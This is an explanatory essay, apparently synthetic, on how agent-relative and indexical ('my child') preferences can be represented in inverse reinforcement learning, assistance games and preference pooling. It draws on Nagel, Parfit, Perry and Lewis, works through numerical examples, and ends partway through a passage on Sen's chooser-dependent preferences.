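# Agent-relative and indexical preferences in value learning and aggregation

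## What it means for a preference to refer to the person who holds it

An agent-relative preference is one whose aim depends on who holds it. Suppose Ana and Ben each have one child, and each says "I want my child to thrive". Although they use the same words, Ana wants her daughter Cleo to thrive and Ben wants his son Dan to thrive, and if a good school has one place left, they compete for it. Many human preferences work this way, so anyone who wants an AI system to act on what people value has to decide how the system should represent the word "my". Because most such systems serve more than one person, the designer also has to decide what happens when Ana's "my" and Ben's "my" refer to different children.

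An agent-neutral preference has the same aim no matter who holds it. If Ana and Ben both want children to do well, no matter whose, either could hand the job to the other and lose nothing.

The terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" come from moral philosophy, where they apply to reasons for acting. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970, and Derek Parfit gave it its present name in 1984. Nagel's test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* presents it, is to write the reason as a general principle, using p for the person who has it, and check whether the condition mentions p. "If an act will make someone happy, p has reason to promote it" is agent-neutral because its condition does not mention p. Replacing "someone" with "p's friend" makes the principle agent-relative. Parfit's test is whether a moral theory gives everyone common aims, which makes it agent-neutral,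 or gives different people different aims, which makes it agent-relative. The two tests classify cases the same way if every reason is a reason to bring about some outcome, but some philosophers deny that every reason is of this kind.

Nagel and Parfit were not writing about preferences, and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2009), in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, observes that philosophers have never agreed on what sort of thing the distinction applies to. Parfit's version is the easiest to apply to preferences, since a preference, like a moral theory on his account, comes with an aim. One of his cautions also applies. People with a common aim may have to do different things because their situations differ. For example, Ana can help the village school by teaching, and Ben can help it by mending its roof. This difference in means does not by itself make the preference agent-relative.

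An indexical preference (also called "self-locating" or "de se") is one that its holder frames in terms of "I", "my" or "now", so its target depends on who holds it and when. John Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), described the corresponding feature of belief. Shoppers who would all say "I am making a mess" are in the same state of mind but believe different things, because each belief is about a different person. David Lewis, in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), extended the idea to desire. On his account, to want something is to want to have a certain property, such as being healthy. If Ana and Ben each want their own child to thrive, they want the same property, that of having a child who thrives, but an event that gave Ana this property would not satisfy Ben's desire. Perry and Lewis both argued that no name can replace "I" in such attitudes.

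Agent-relativity and indexicality usually come together, but they are different. Agent-relativity concerns whether aims differ from holder to holder, while indexicality concerns how a holder thinks of her own aim. For example, Ana might sit at the back of a dark school hall and want the girl in the torn costume to get through her lines, without realising that the girl is Cleo. Her wish is about Cleo, but it has no "my" in it.

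### Partial without being selfish

Agent-relative preferences need not be selfish, as Parfit's own cases show, though the textbook example is wanting one's own welfare. *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams 1989) quotes his description of common-sense morality, in which each of us should give some priority to people who stand in certain relations to us, including our children, friends, patients, clients and fellow citizens. Soldiers on opposing sides who die for their countries are all acting on agent-relative preferences. Someone who drives through the night to sit with a sick friend may give up a good deal to do it, and her preference is agent-relative only because someone else in her place would have gone to a friend of their own.

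Promises also create reasons that refer to the person who holds them, though in a different way. If Ana has promised to be at the school by four, she has a reason to keep her promise, which is different from a reason to ensure that as many promises as possible are kept. A handout on Nagel in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) groups promises with reasons against personally doing certain things to people. It separates these from reasons that come from a person's chosen projects, such as climbing Kilimanjaro, and from special obligations to those close to us.

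According to the handout, Nagel was less confident about the special obligations and thought that a purely agent-neutral view of value might account for them. In the parental example, perhaps children do better when somebody in particular favours them, in which case an impartial observer would also want Ana to put Cleo first. This would justify Ana's partiality as a policy, but it would not describe her preference, because she wants Cleo to thrive and may have no view on how well parental favouritism works across the population.

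### Three ways to write down one wish

Ana's wish can go into a machine in any of these forms:

- **Named form:** "Ana's daughter Cleo thrives."
- **Self-referring form:** "The child of whoever holds this preference thrives." This is a rule that picks out a target for each holder.
- **Generalised form:** "Every parent's child thrives." This is the agent-neutral preference that results from applying the rule to everyone.

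The differences appear when an AI system is the one acting and a stranger's child could use its help. Suppose a tutoring system has ten free hours. Each hour would do one unit of good if spent on Cleo and three if spent on Femi, a boy Ana has never met.

With the named form, the system gives all ten hours to Cleo. It would do this no matter who owned it, even Femi's mother, and Femi would affect its plans only where he helped or hindered Cleo. With the generalised form, the system gives all ten hours to Femi, as long as later hours do as much good as earlier ones.

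The self-referring form of the rule doesn't determine whom to tutor until someone specifies who the holder is. If the system applies the rule on Ana's behalf, it tutors Cleo, and if it applies the rule on behalf of Femi's mother, it tutors Femi. If the system adopts the rule as its own preference, the holder is the system, which has no child. The rule then refers either to nothing or to whatever is most like the system's child, perhaps a later version of its software, which no parent intended.

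The named form is about as partial as a preference can be, yet it is agent-neutral, since everyone who adopts it has the same aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a principle can contain a proper name without referring back to the agent, or refer back to the agent without containing a proper name. A machine can therefore adopt the named form without having to work out who "I" refers to. But if Ana has a second child, the named form leaves the baby out, whereas the self-referring form covers it from birth.

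Another confusion is to treat the self-referring form as the generalised one because it applies to everybody. Egoism also applies to everybody, but it tells each person to maximise his or her own welfare, not everyone's. Similarly, "every parent has reason to help his or her own child" does not entail "every parent has reason to help every child". Philosophers have tried to derive agent-neutrality from this kind of universality, but according to the encyclopedia's entry, these attempts encourage people to conflate the two. Moving from Ana's rule to the generalised form requires a further argument.

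Distinguishing the forms is harder from evidence than on paper. Philip Pettit defined an agent-relative reason as one that nobody can state in full without a pronoun referring back to the person who has it. The entry objects that if reasons are simply facts, "a beer now would make me happy" reports the same fact as a sentence that replaces "me" with the drinker's initials and "now" with the clock time, so the pronoun isn't needed. Its remedy is to look at the principle behind the reason instead of the single statement. But a machine that watches Ana pack Cleo's lunch observes only single acts. The packed lunch fits both "Cleo thrives" and "the holder's child thrives". It also fits "every parent's child thrives", since Cleo is a child and Ana is the adult in the kitchen.

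### Care weights

A little notation makes these differences easier to compute with. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* offers a simple model. Let x_j be the welfare of person j, meaning how well j's own life is going. Person i then tries to maximise

u_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j

where the sum runs over everyone, i included, and the care weight w_ij is how much i values a unit of j's welfare. By convention each person's weight on himself or herself is 1, and no weight is negative, which rules out spite.

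A completely selfish person gives everyone else a weight of 0, so u_i is just x_i. A fully impartial person gives everyone a weight of 1, so u_i is the sum of all welfare. Parents fall in between, like the mother in the primer's example, who gives 1/2 to her partner, 1/2 to each of her children and 1/10,000 to every person outside the family. The smallest number of strangers she would give up her life to save is 10,000. A unit of welfare for one of her children matters as much to her as a unit for each of 5,000 children outside the family.

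The weights can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each person who cares and a column for each person cared about. Ana's row has 1/2 under Cleo, and Ben's has 1/2 under Dan. Learning the named form means copying Ana's row. The self-referring form is a rule that fills in any person's row by putting 1/2 under that person's own children. In the generalised form, every row has the same weight under every child. A system that had learned the whole grid would still need someone to tell it whose row to act on.

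In the model, the same weights can also produce behaviour that looks stingy in one setting and generous in another. One example is a country of ten million rich people, with ten million poor people outside it who have a hundredth of the wealth. If welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, gaining $100 raises a poor person's welfare about a hundred times as much as losing it lowers a rich person's. A rich citizen who gives every other person's welfare a weight w relative to her own will donate privately only if w is above 1/100. She will support a law that takes $100 from every citizen and gives it to the poor if w is above roughly one in a billion, because the law helps ten million poor people and she bears only one of the losses herself. A machine might therefore mistake her for an egoist if it saw only her bank statements, or for a philanthropist if it saw only her votes.

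The notation fits some preferences badly because every entry in the grid is a weight on somebody's welfare. The grid can't represent a preference about a promise or about Kilimanjaro. Even loyalty to a person fits only loosely. Adams points out that a lawyer's concern for her client rests largely on a deeper aim of keeping faith with the client, and that she also aims to respect the client's autonomy. Advancing the client's interests further need not advance her aims further. Care weights work well enough for calculations about parents and children but are much less reliable for promises.

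### From a person's wish to a machine's objective

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or judgements, so that programmers don't have to write it all down. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), one family of methods, looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour makes sense. For example, if Ana drives across town every Saturday to Cleo's swimming lesson, a wish for Cleo to swim explains the trips better than a fondness for driving does.

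A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, higher for better, and the system chooses the actions it expects to bring the largest total over time. The function R(s) scores a state of the world s. It has no input for "me" unless the designer adds one, as in R(s, i), the score of state s for person i. A reward model is a reward function that developers train on people's comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same request, and the trained model then scores new answers.

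Pooling means combining many people's preferences into one objective or ranking. Developers can add up utilities, hold a vote, or train a single reward model on everyone's comparisons. Parfit's example of the fishermen shows why pooling is appealing. None of the fathers is selfish, but each can feed his own children slightly better by fishing without restraint, whatever the others do. If they all do so, all the children eat much worse. Parfit considered replacing the fathers' separate aims with an agent-neutral theory on which each person does whatever best achieves everyone's aims. As Adams remarks, such a theory needs a principle for adding up the aims, and Parfit does not mention one there.

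The choice of principle can reverse the verdict. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* gives an example in which two parents consider buying their child an expensive toy. The toy would raise the child's welfare, x, by 10 and lower each parent's by 9. The parents value the child's welfare as much as their own and do not care about each other, so each parent's u rises by 1. The selfish child's u rises by 10, and all three are in favour. Buying the toy raises the sum of the three u's by 12 but lowers the sum of the three x's by 8, because the sum of u's counts the child's gain three times, once for the child and once for each parent. John Harsanyi's theorem, the best-known argument that pooling should be a weighted sum, does not specify which of these quantities to sum.

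Extrapolation is working out what a person would want with more knowledge, time and reflection. Ana insists that Cleo take piano lessons, but she might want something else for her if she knew how much Cleo dreaded them. It is much less clear whether reflection would also change how much Ana favors Cleo over Femi. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), combines extrapolation with pooling by having an AI act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes have in common.

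Any method for giving a machine human values therefore raises two questions about Ana's wish. The first is whether the method learns it as "Cleo thrives", "the holder's child thrives" or "every parent's child thrives". The second is whether pooling her wish with the preferences of Ben and a few million other people produces a goal that counts Femi and Cleo equally, or one that still favours whichever child more people care about.

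## Replacing "my" with a name: inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

If a system works for one known person, the simplest way to handle "my" is to replace it with a name. When Ana says "I want my child to thrive", "my child" refers to Cleo. As long as Cleo is her only child, her wish comes true in exactly the outcomes where Cleo thrives. A system that chooses actions by ranking outcomes will therefore behave the same way whether its designer writes down Ana's words or "Ana's daughter Cleo thrives".

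In Perry's example about "I", a shopper knows that someone in the shop is making a mess, but he doesn't stop until he thinks "it's me". This does not obviously count against replacing "my" with a name, because the system is not Ana and never has to think of her as "me". It only has to know which person she is, and an account name or a face will usually settle that. A robot also has to know which arm is its own, but that is knowledge about its controls and need not appear in its goal. Using a name also has a practical advantage, since Ana, Ben and an outside auditor can all read the goal and take it to mean the same thing.

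If this is right, a value learner only has to find out what Ana wants and record it in the third person. Inverse reinforcement learning seems well suited to this.

### From behaviour to a reward function

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes its definition of IRL from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

The designer first describes the world as a set of states, such as "Saturday, ten o'clock, Ana at home", and lists the actions that lead from one state to another. Then come the features, φ_1(s) to φ_k(s), which are numbers that describe a state, such as whether Cleo is swimming or how long Ana has been driving. In the common linear version, the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

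R(s) = θ_1 φ_1(s) + … + θ_k φ_k(s)

The learner knows the features but not the weights θ.

It also needs a link from reward to behaviour. If the learner took Ana to be perfectly rational, a single lapse on her part could rule out her true reward function. Many methods therefore treat her as noisily rational, which means that she chooses better courses of action more often but not always:

P(τ | θ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(β R(τ′))

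Here τ is a course of action, R(τ) is the total reward along it, and the sum runs over every course of action Ana could have taken. The number β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights θ, given what Ana did, is proportional to P(τ | θ) times the prior probability of those weights.

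Suppose that driving to the pool is worth 2 more to Ana than staying at home if she cares about Cleo's swimming, and 1 less if she doesn't. With β = 1, she drives with probability 0.88 if she cares and 0.27 if she doesn't. Each trip multiplies the learner's odds that she cares by about 3.3. If she drives on three Saturdays, a learner that starts at even odds ends with a 97 per cent probability that she cares.

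In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best with a β that assumed a moderately reliable human. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching. If it expects perfection, many different rewards predict the same path, so it can't tell them apart.

### The robot that wants coffee

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a flaw in having the robot simply adopt the reward function it has learned. People's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, and a robot that adopted their reward function would want coffee for itself.

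The error comes from how the designer wrote the feature. Suppose the feature is "I have coffee", or φ(s, i), which equals 1 if agent i has coffee in state s and 0 otherwise. While the learner watches Ana, i is Ana, and the learner correctly finds a large weight, say 5. When the robot uses the same function to plan, i becomes the robot, so keeping the cup scores 5 and handing it to Ana scores 0. If the designer had written "Ana has coffee", the learner would have found the same correct weight, but keeping the cup would score 0 and handing it over would score 5.

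Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remove the flaw by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward. They formalise this as a game between a human and a robot, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Games of this type are also called assistance games. Both players see the state of the world, s, and both act. Only the human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ. In each round both players receive the same payoff, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's.

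In their worked example, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human can make two items, and the robot can make either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human makes two staples and the robot concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3. Its average estimate of θ is 1/6, so it makes 90 staples, which it expects to be worth 75 to the human, compared with 50 for making 50 of each. The game's state records how many paperclips and staples the human owns but includes no stock for the robot, so the robot can't have a preference for owning staples itself.

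Making the human's reward the robot's payoff therefore has the same effect as putting Ana's name into the feature. The designer can keep the wording "I have coffee", as long as "I" always refers to the human player. The same goes for "my child". With Ana as the holder, "the holder's child thrives" is about Cleo, so the robot has no reason to look for a child of its own.

### Three explanations for a packed lunch

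Once it is settled whose preference counts, the robot still has to work out what the preference is. Ana's packed lunch fits all three forms of her wish, even the generalised one, since Cleo may be the only child she can reach from her kitchen. A designer could write the three forms as features: Cleo's welfare, the welfare of Ana's children, and the total welfare of all children. On an ordinary morning, anything that raises Cleo's welfare by one unit raises all three features by one unit. Each action then has the same probability under all three hypotheses, so observing even a thousand packed lunches doesn't change the odds between them.

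*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this sort of ambiguity, which it calls experimental, from ambiguity in how a reward function is written down, which it treats as superficial. A learner can remove experimental ambiguity by watching behaviour in several environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly concludes that a learner cannot identify the reward by watching one expert in one environment, and needs at least two environments that differ enough. The cooperative game does not solve this problem by itself. As *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only a single environment.

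For Ana, a different enough environment is one in which Cleo's interests come apart from those of other children. Three such observations would separate the hypotheses, if we suppose for the last of them that Ben has the same preference as Ana:

| New observation | "Cleo thrives" | "The holder's child thrives" | "Every parent's child thrives" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana can give Cleo one unit of help or Femi three | Helps Cleo | Helps Cleo | Helps Femi |
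| Ana has a baby, who gains more than Cleo from an hour of her time | Spends it on Cleo | Spends it on the baby | Spends it on the baby |
| Ben can give his son Dan one unit of help or Femi three | Is indifferent | Helps Dan | Helps Femi |

The learner can learn more from a single choice of this kind than from years of lunches. With β = 1, Ana picks Cleo in the first row with probability 0.73 if she cares only about Cleo or only about her own child, and 0.12 if she cares equally about all children. Seeing her pick Cleo once therefore multiplies the odds against impartiality by about six. Leaving noise aside, the choice shows that she values a unit of Femi's welfare at less than a third of a unit of Cleo's, though she may still give Femi some weight. To narrow down how much, the learner would need to see her choose at other exchange rates.

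The learner also has to know what Ana was able to do. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) discusses two people who share a burrito at a food truck. Sharing suggests that they are close, but much less strongly if the truck was nearly out of food. The paper's model weighs what a pair want against physical effort and social discomfort, and it captured people's inferences about such stories in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants. Similarly, a learner whose model left out the limits on what Ana could do would wrongly attribute her neglect of Femi to indifference.

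Ana can help by choosing what to show the system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person does not always teach best by acting as she would if nobody were watching. In the office-supplies game with θ = 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns her 1.02, but it can lead the robot to make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. Making one of each earns her 1.00 and leads the robot to make the mixed batch, which is worth 50. In the navigation task, across 500 random reward functions, the robot also estimated the reward better from demonstrations the human chose for teaching than from ordinary expert ones. Ana could likewise let the system see her choose between Cleo and Femi, though this only works if she knows that the system is uncertain.

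The ambiguity does little harm while Ana acts alone, because all three hypotheses recommend the lunch. It becomes dangerous when an AI acts for her with more power than she has. Suppose the system could influence a school district's budget, and one option would raise Cleo's welfare by 5 and lower that of 400 other children by 1 each. A system that had learned "Cleo thrives" would take the option, while one that had learned "every parent's child thrives" would calculate a net loss of 395 and refuse. Ana never had the power to make such choices, so the training data don't include them, but the system now has to act in situations where the hypotheses disagree.

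*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a learned reward can transfer to new environments before the learner has fully identified it, if the effects of actions varied enough across the environments it learned from. But the effects of actions don't vary in that way across Ana's mornings at home, so the result doesn't show that a reward learned there would transfer to the school budget.

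### How two partial parents come to look impartial

In the cases so far, the learner has had information about whose behaviour it observes. Developers who collect behaviour from many people may discard that information, which causes a different kind of error.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have ten units of effort to divide between two children, Cleo and Dan. Ana spends nine on Cleo and one on Dan, while Ben spends nine on Dan and one on Cleo. A learner fits a single reward function to all 20 units, treating each as a noisy choice between the two children and ignoring who made it. Each child receives ten units in total, so the best fit gives them equal weight.

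Two impartial parents who each spent five units on each child would produce the same totals, as would one impartial person with 20 units to spend. The learner cannot tell these cases apart. If Ana then lets the learner allocate her next ten hours, it has no reason to prefer Cleo, although Ana would have spent nine of them on Cleo.

The weights are equal because the sample is balanced, and the learner hasn't discovered that anyone values Cleo and Dan equally. If Cleo's father were added to the sample, giving nine units to Cleo and one to Dan, the totals would be 19 and 11, and the same method would favour Cleo. Equal weights might still be a good policy for a school that serves both families.

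The model recovers the split if it includes the feature "own child", which equals 1 when the person acting spends a unit on his or her own child. The parent picks his or her own child in 18 of the 20 choices, so the fitted probability of doing so is 0.9. With β = 1, this corresponds to a reward difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, between one's own child and the other. This model also fits the data far better than the model with equal weights. It gives the 20 choices a probability of 0.9^18 × 0.1^2, about 0.0015, compared with (1/2)^20, about one in a million, which is a ratio of nearly 1,600 to 1.

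The nine-to-one split does not determine Ana's care weight. In the noisy model, the unit she gives Dan is something like a slip. But if welfare rises with the logarithm of effort, so that each further unit helps a child less than the last, a perfectly rational Ana who valued Dan's welfare at one ninth of Cleo's would also split her effort nine to one. The two accounts predict different choices if the tenth unit could help Dan far more than before.

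A defender of the named form can reasonably reply to the two-parent example that the designer should have fitted two reward functions. Ana's would give most of the weight to Cleo and Ben's would give most of it to Dan, with no mention of "own". *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that can learn separate reward weights even from unlabelled demonstrations, by sorting them into clusters and fitting weights to each. Given ten-unit records from many parents like Ana and Ben, such a method could plausibly find one cluster that favours Cleo and another that favours Dan.

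But suppose Femi's mother signs up. The clusters don't help predict whom she will favour, except perhaps by suggesting Cleo or Dan. A learner with the feature "own child" predicts at once that she will favour Femi. It also needs fewer weights, and the difference grows with the number of people. For 1,000 parents with one child each, the named form needs a million weights, one for each pair of parent and child. The rule needs two, one for a parent's own child and one for everybody else's, along with a list of who is whose child.

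This also affects the remedy of watching several people, because the 2022 identifiability result concerns experts who all maximise the same reward in different environments. Ana and Ben share a reward if it takes the person as an argument, R(s, i), but not if it depends on the state alone. In the latter case, a learner that treats them as two experts maximising the same reward will make the error in the example.

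### Models that infer who cares about whom

Cognitive scientists built a learner with such a slot some years ago, as a model of how children acquire a morality. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, start from utilities much like the care-weight formula and ask where the weights come from. Apart from an overall factor for how much person i cares about others at all, their answer for a pair of people amounts to

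w_ij = b_ij + Σ_p v_ip f_p(i, j)

The relationships p are kinship, shared group membership, common humanity and two forms of reciprocity. The function f_p(i, j) is 1 if i and j stand in relationship p and 0 otherwise. The weight v_ip is how much i cares about people who stand in that relationship to her. For kinship, f is 1 for Ana and Cleo, 0 for Ana and Dan, and 1 for Ben and Dan, so the same weight on kinship makes Ana partial to Cleo and Ben partial to Dan. The term b_ij covers whatever i feels about j that no relationship explains. In the terms used for Ana's wish, the sum over relationships represents preferences in the self-referring form, and b_ij represents those in the named form.

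The learner infers the weights with the noisy-rationality formula and Bayes' rule. It also assumes that members of a group resemble one another, so what it learns about one person informs its guesses about the rest. In simulations with 20 agents and up to 2,000 observed decisions, it quickly worked out the weights of its own kin and group, whom it saw most, and remained unsure about outsiders. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model learning at this level because people in a culture may each value their own siblings highly without valuing other people's siblings.

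The model is limited as an account of parents because it assumes that the learner knows from the start who is kin to whom and that every relationship is symmetric. "Kin" therefore can't distinguish Ana's daughter from Ana's mother, though a designer could fix this by adding a one-way relation, "is a parent of". *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and Abeliuk, 2018) developed the approach for moral dilemmas, using limited data to infer both individuals' weights on concepts such as "kin" and the norms of their group.

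More recent work separates motives better, but most of it has less room to represent "own". In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose between two ways of paying themselves and another player. Each of the four payoffs ranged from 1 to 5, giving 625 possible games. This variety matters because many earlier experiments had people divide a fixed sum. A person who has more then can't give without also narrowing the gap, so the experimenter can't tell generosity from dislike of inequality. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 candidate utility functions and chose one with seven parameters. Most people placed a reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily.

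The model can express "my own payoff" because its parameters refer to the chooser and the other player, whoever they are. An observer who has learned the typical weights can predict that a new chooser will favour herself. But the utility function identifies the recipient only as the other player, and has no term for whether that player is the chooser's child. The nine-to-one figure for oneself against a stranger is therefore of little use in predicting how a chooser would weigh Cleo against Dan.

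Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, work on a harder problem, in which the learner knows neither what each agent enjoys for its own sake nor how much it cares about others. Agent i's reward in a group of n agents is

R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) Σ_k≠i r_k

where r_i is what i enjoys and λ_i is its level of altruism, negative for an agent that likes to see others lose. In a single group the two are hard to separate, because a cook who passes the onions may be kind or may just enjoy passing onions. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that seeing each agent in two sufficiently different groups is enough to determine λ_i exactly and r_i up to a constant. In random three-player games, on a scale where guessing scores 1, their best method had an error in altruism of 0.024 when it saw several groups and 0.352 when it saw only one.

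They also show what can happen when a learner gets the separation wrong. In a simulated kitchen with three slightly hostile chefs, they used the inferred rewards to train AI partners and raised the level of altruism. Partners trained with their own method became more helpful, as intended. With a rival method that had not separated the motives, more altruism did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse.

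This strongly supports watching people in varied company, at least among simulated agents. But the model can't describe Ana, because Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone it meets, so the same λ applies to both Cleo and Dan. They say that researchers could relax this assumption. Doing so would mean replacing λ_i with a weight for each pair of people or, better, for each kind of relationship.

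A separate line of research studies how to learn the weight people give to values such as comfort or efficiency. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people agree on how well an action serves each value and differ only in how much weight they give it. Agent j's reward is then R_j(s, a) = Σ_v w_jv R_v(s, a), where R_v scores an action on value v and w_jv is the weight agent j gives that value. The system learns the scores from comparisons and then uses IRL to find each agent's weights.

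Their tests used simulated agents. For firefighters who weighed good professional practice against saving as many lives as possible whatever the consequences, the method recovered the weights almost exactly. For drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, it reproduced the routes perfectly but did not always recover the weights. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the method estimated roughly 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads also tend to save fuel, so preferring speed and preferring low fuel use lead to the same routes. This is the same problem as with the packed lunch, and the error would show up in the predicted routes on a network where faster routes burned more fuel.

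As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues set it up, the model does not represent "own". The score R_v(s, a) does not depend on who is judging, so an hour with Cleo gets the same score for "looking after one's own child" whether Ana or Ben is the judge. A designer could list "Cleo's welfare" and "Dan's welfare" as separate values and let Ana and Ben weight them differently, which brings back the named grid. Or the designer could add the acting person's identity to the state, which makes "own child" an ordinary feature.

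Related work on whole societies makes the same assumption. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) groups people with similar weights and leaves person-specific meanings to future research. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with notation that lets each agent understand a value differently, but then adopts a shared social meaning so that people's value systems can be compared. A shared meaning is reasonable for sustainability, but for "family comes first" it removes the part of the meaning that differs between Ana and Ben.

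None of this rules out using names, because a reward with a slot for the person is still a third-person description. The sentence "for each person i, the child of i thrives" contains no "I" or "my". The system can look up who Ana is, look up who her children are, and act on the result. It can repeat the lookup when the baby arrives, which fixes the named form's most obvious weakness. But the method needs "Ana" to refer to exactly one person, so it has a problem if there are two copies of her who both say "my".

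## The case that the reference to oneself cannot be replaced by a name

Replacing "my" with a name works only if someone knows which person the name refers to. People normally know this about themselves without thinking. But Perry and Lewis described people who don't, and who cannot act on what they want even though they have all the other information they need.

Lewis borrows an example from an earlier paper of Perry's, in which an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the library at Stanford. Lingens reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library. He may even read that Lingens is in aisle five on the sixth floor. To find his way out, he also needs to know that he is Lingens, and he can't learn that from the books alone.

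Perry argues that neither a name nor a description can replace "I" in explaining why someone acts. Coming to believe "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped his trolley only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". Descriptions also fail. Perry imagines thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he has shaved and gone to a different shop. His belief that the bearded philosopher is making a mess would be false, but his belief "I am making a mess" would still be true. The word "now" raises the same problem. A professor who has known all along that a meeting starts at noon gets up from his desk only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

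Lewis argues that Lingens could know every fact about the world and still not know who he is. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. They have no more facts about the world to learn, so they must lack another kind of knowledge. Lewis considers third-person knowledge incomplete but not misleading, like a map that doesn't mark the reader's location.

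*The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) disputes the link between indexicals and action. It argues that a person can generally act without taking account of the relation between a word like "I" and its referent, and that the relations she does have to consider are mostly of other kinds. When Ana catches a ball, for example, she has to allow for its distance and speed, and the thought "I am Ana" would not help. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, replies that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he meant in 1979. Both sides can be right about their own cases. Ana's eyes and arm belong to the same body, so she doesn't have to work out whose arm to move, while Lingens has to recognize that a man in a book is himself.

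### Centred worlds

Philosophers commonly treat a desire as dividing possible worlds (complete ways things could be) into those that satisfy it and those that don't. According to Lewis, W. V. Quine saw a difficulty with this when a cat running from a dog wants to be on a roof. Some possible world contains two cats, both like this one, with one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws. It isn't clear whether that world satisfies the cat's desire.

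Quine considered marking a point in each world but did not adopt the idea. The result is a centred world, which here means a world plus a marked person (or cat) and a marked time. The world with two cats gives two centred worlds, and the cat wants one and fears the other. Lewis proposed that people want properties, which is nearly equivalent. The property of being a cat on a roof picks out exactly the centred worlds whose marked inhabitant is a cat on a roof.

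Lewis says that decision theory changes very little if it assigns probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds. Suppose Lingens knows he is one of two lost amnesiacs. The one at Stanford has to go downstairs to get out, and the one in Harvard's Widener Library has to go up. If both go down, Lingens escapes if he is the man at Stanford and stays lost if he is the man at Widener. Both outcomes occur in the same world, so a reward function R(s) has to give them the same score. Adding a person and a time, as in R(s, i, t), lets the score be high for one man and low for the other.

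Perry separates the state a believer is in from what he believes by being in it. Lewis restates this as a scheme in which each belief has two objects. One is a function that takes the believer as input, and the other is its output, a particular person together with a property. For Ana's wish, the function is the self-referring form, "the child of whoever holds this preference thrives", and its output for Ana is the named form, "Cleo thrives". Lewis thinks the scheme works as well as his own but is needlessly complicated.

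The point applies to preferences as well as beliefs. Suppose Ana, who is Cleo's mother, is in a hospital ward with Femi's mother after a bus crash, and neither woman remembers who she is. Both read in the newspaper that Cleo is unhurt and that Femi has broken his leg. Ana believes every word, but she still hopes that her own child is the unhurt one. She already knows how the world is, so she can't be hoping that it is one way rather than another. She is hoping that she is Cleo's mother and not Femi's, and the preference "Cleo thrives" leaves this hope out.

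The omission would do little harm to an assistant working for Ana. If it recognises her face, it can tell her who she is and take her to Cleo, and the hope no longer matters. People are rarely ignorant of who they are, and someone else can usually tell them. Preferences about oneself would be harder to express with names if people had them even when they knew who they were.

### The comfortable chair

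Amartya Sen's "chooser-dependent" preferences may be a case where the reference to oneself cannot be replaced by a name. Sen imagines a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but who takes a worse one if he has to choose for himself. The same guest prefers mangoes to apples but won't take the last mango from the basket. Sen concludes that a description of someone's preferences should include who is choosing.

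Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se*, wants to put the chooser into the content of the preference instead, so that a person's preferences vary only with what they are about. Part of this requires no special theory. Taking a chair and being given one are different courses of events, and a longer description of the party can distinguish them. The other part, according to Ferrante, requires Lewis's account. He casts Sen as the guest and compares three outcomes:

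- The winner of the 1998 Nobel prize in economics takes the best chair.
- Amartya Sen takes the best chair.
- I take the best chair.

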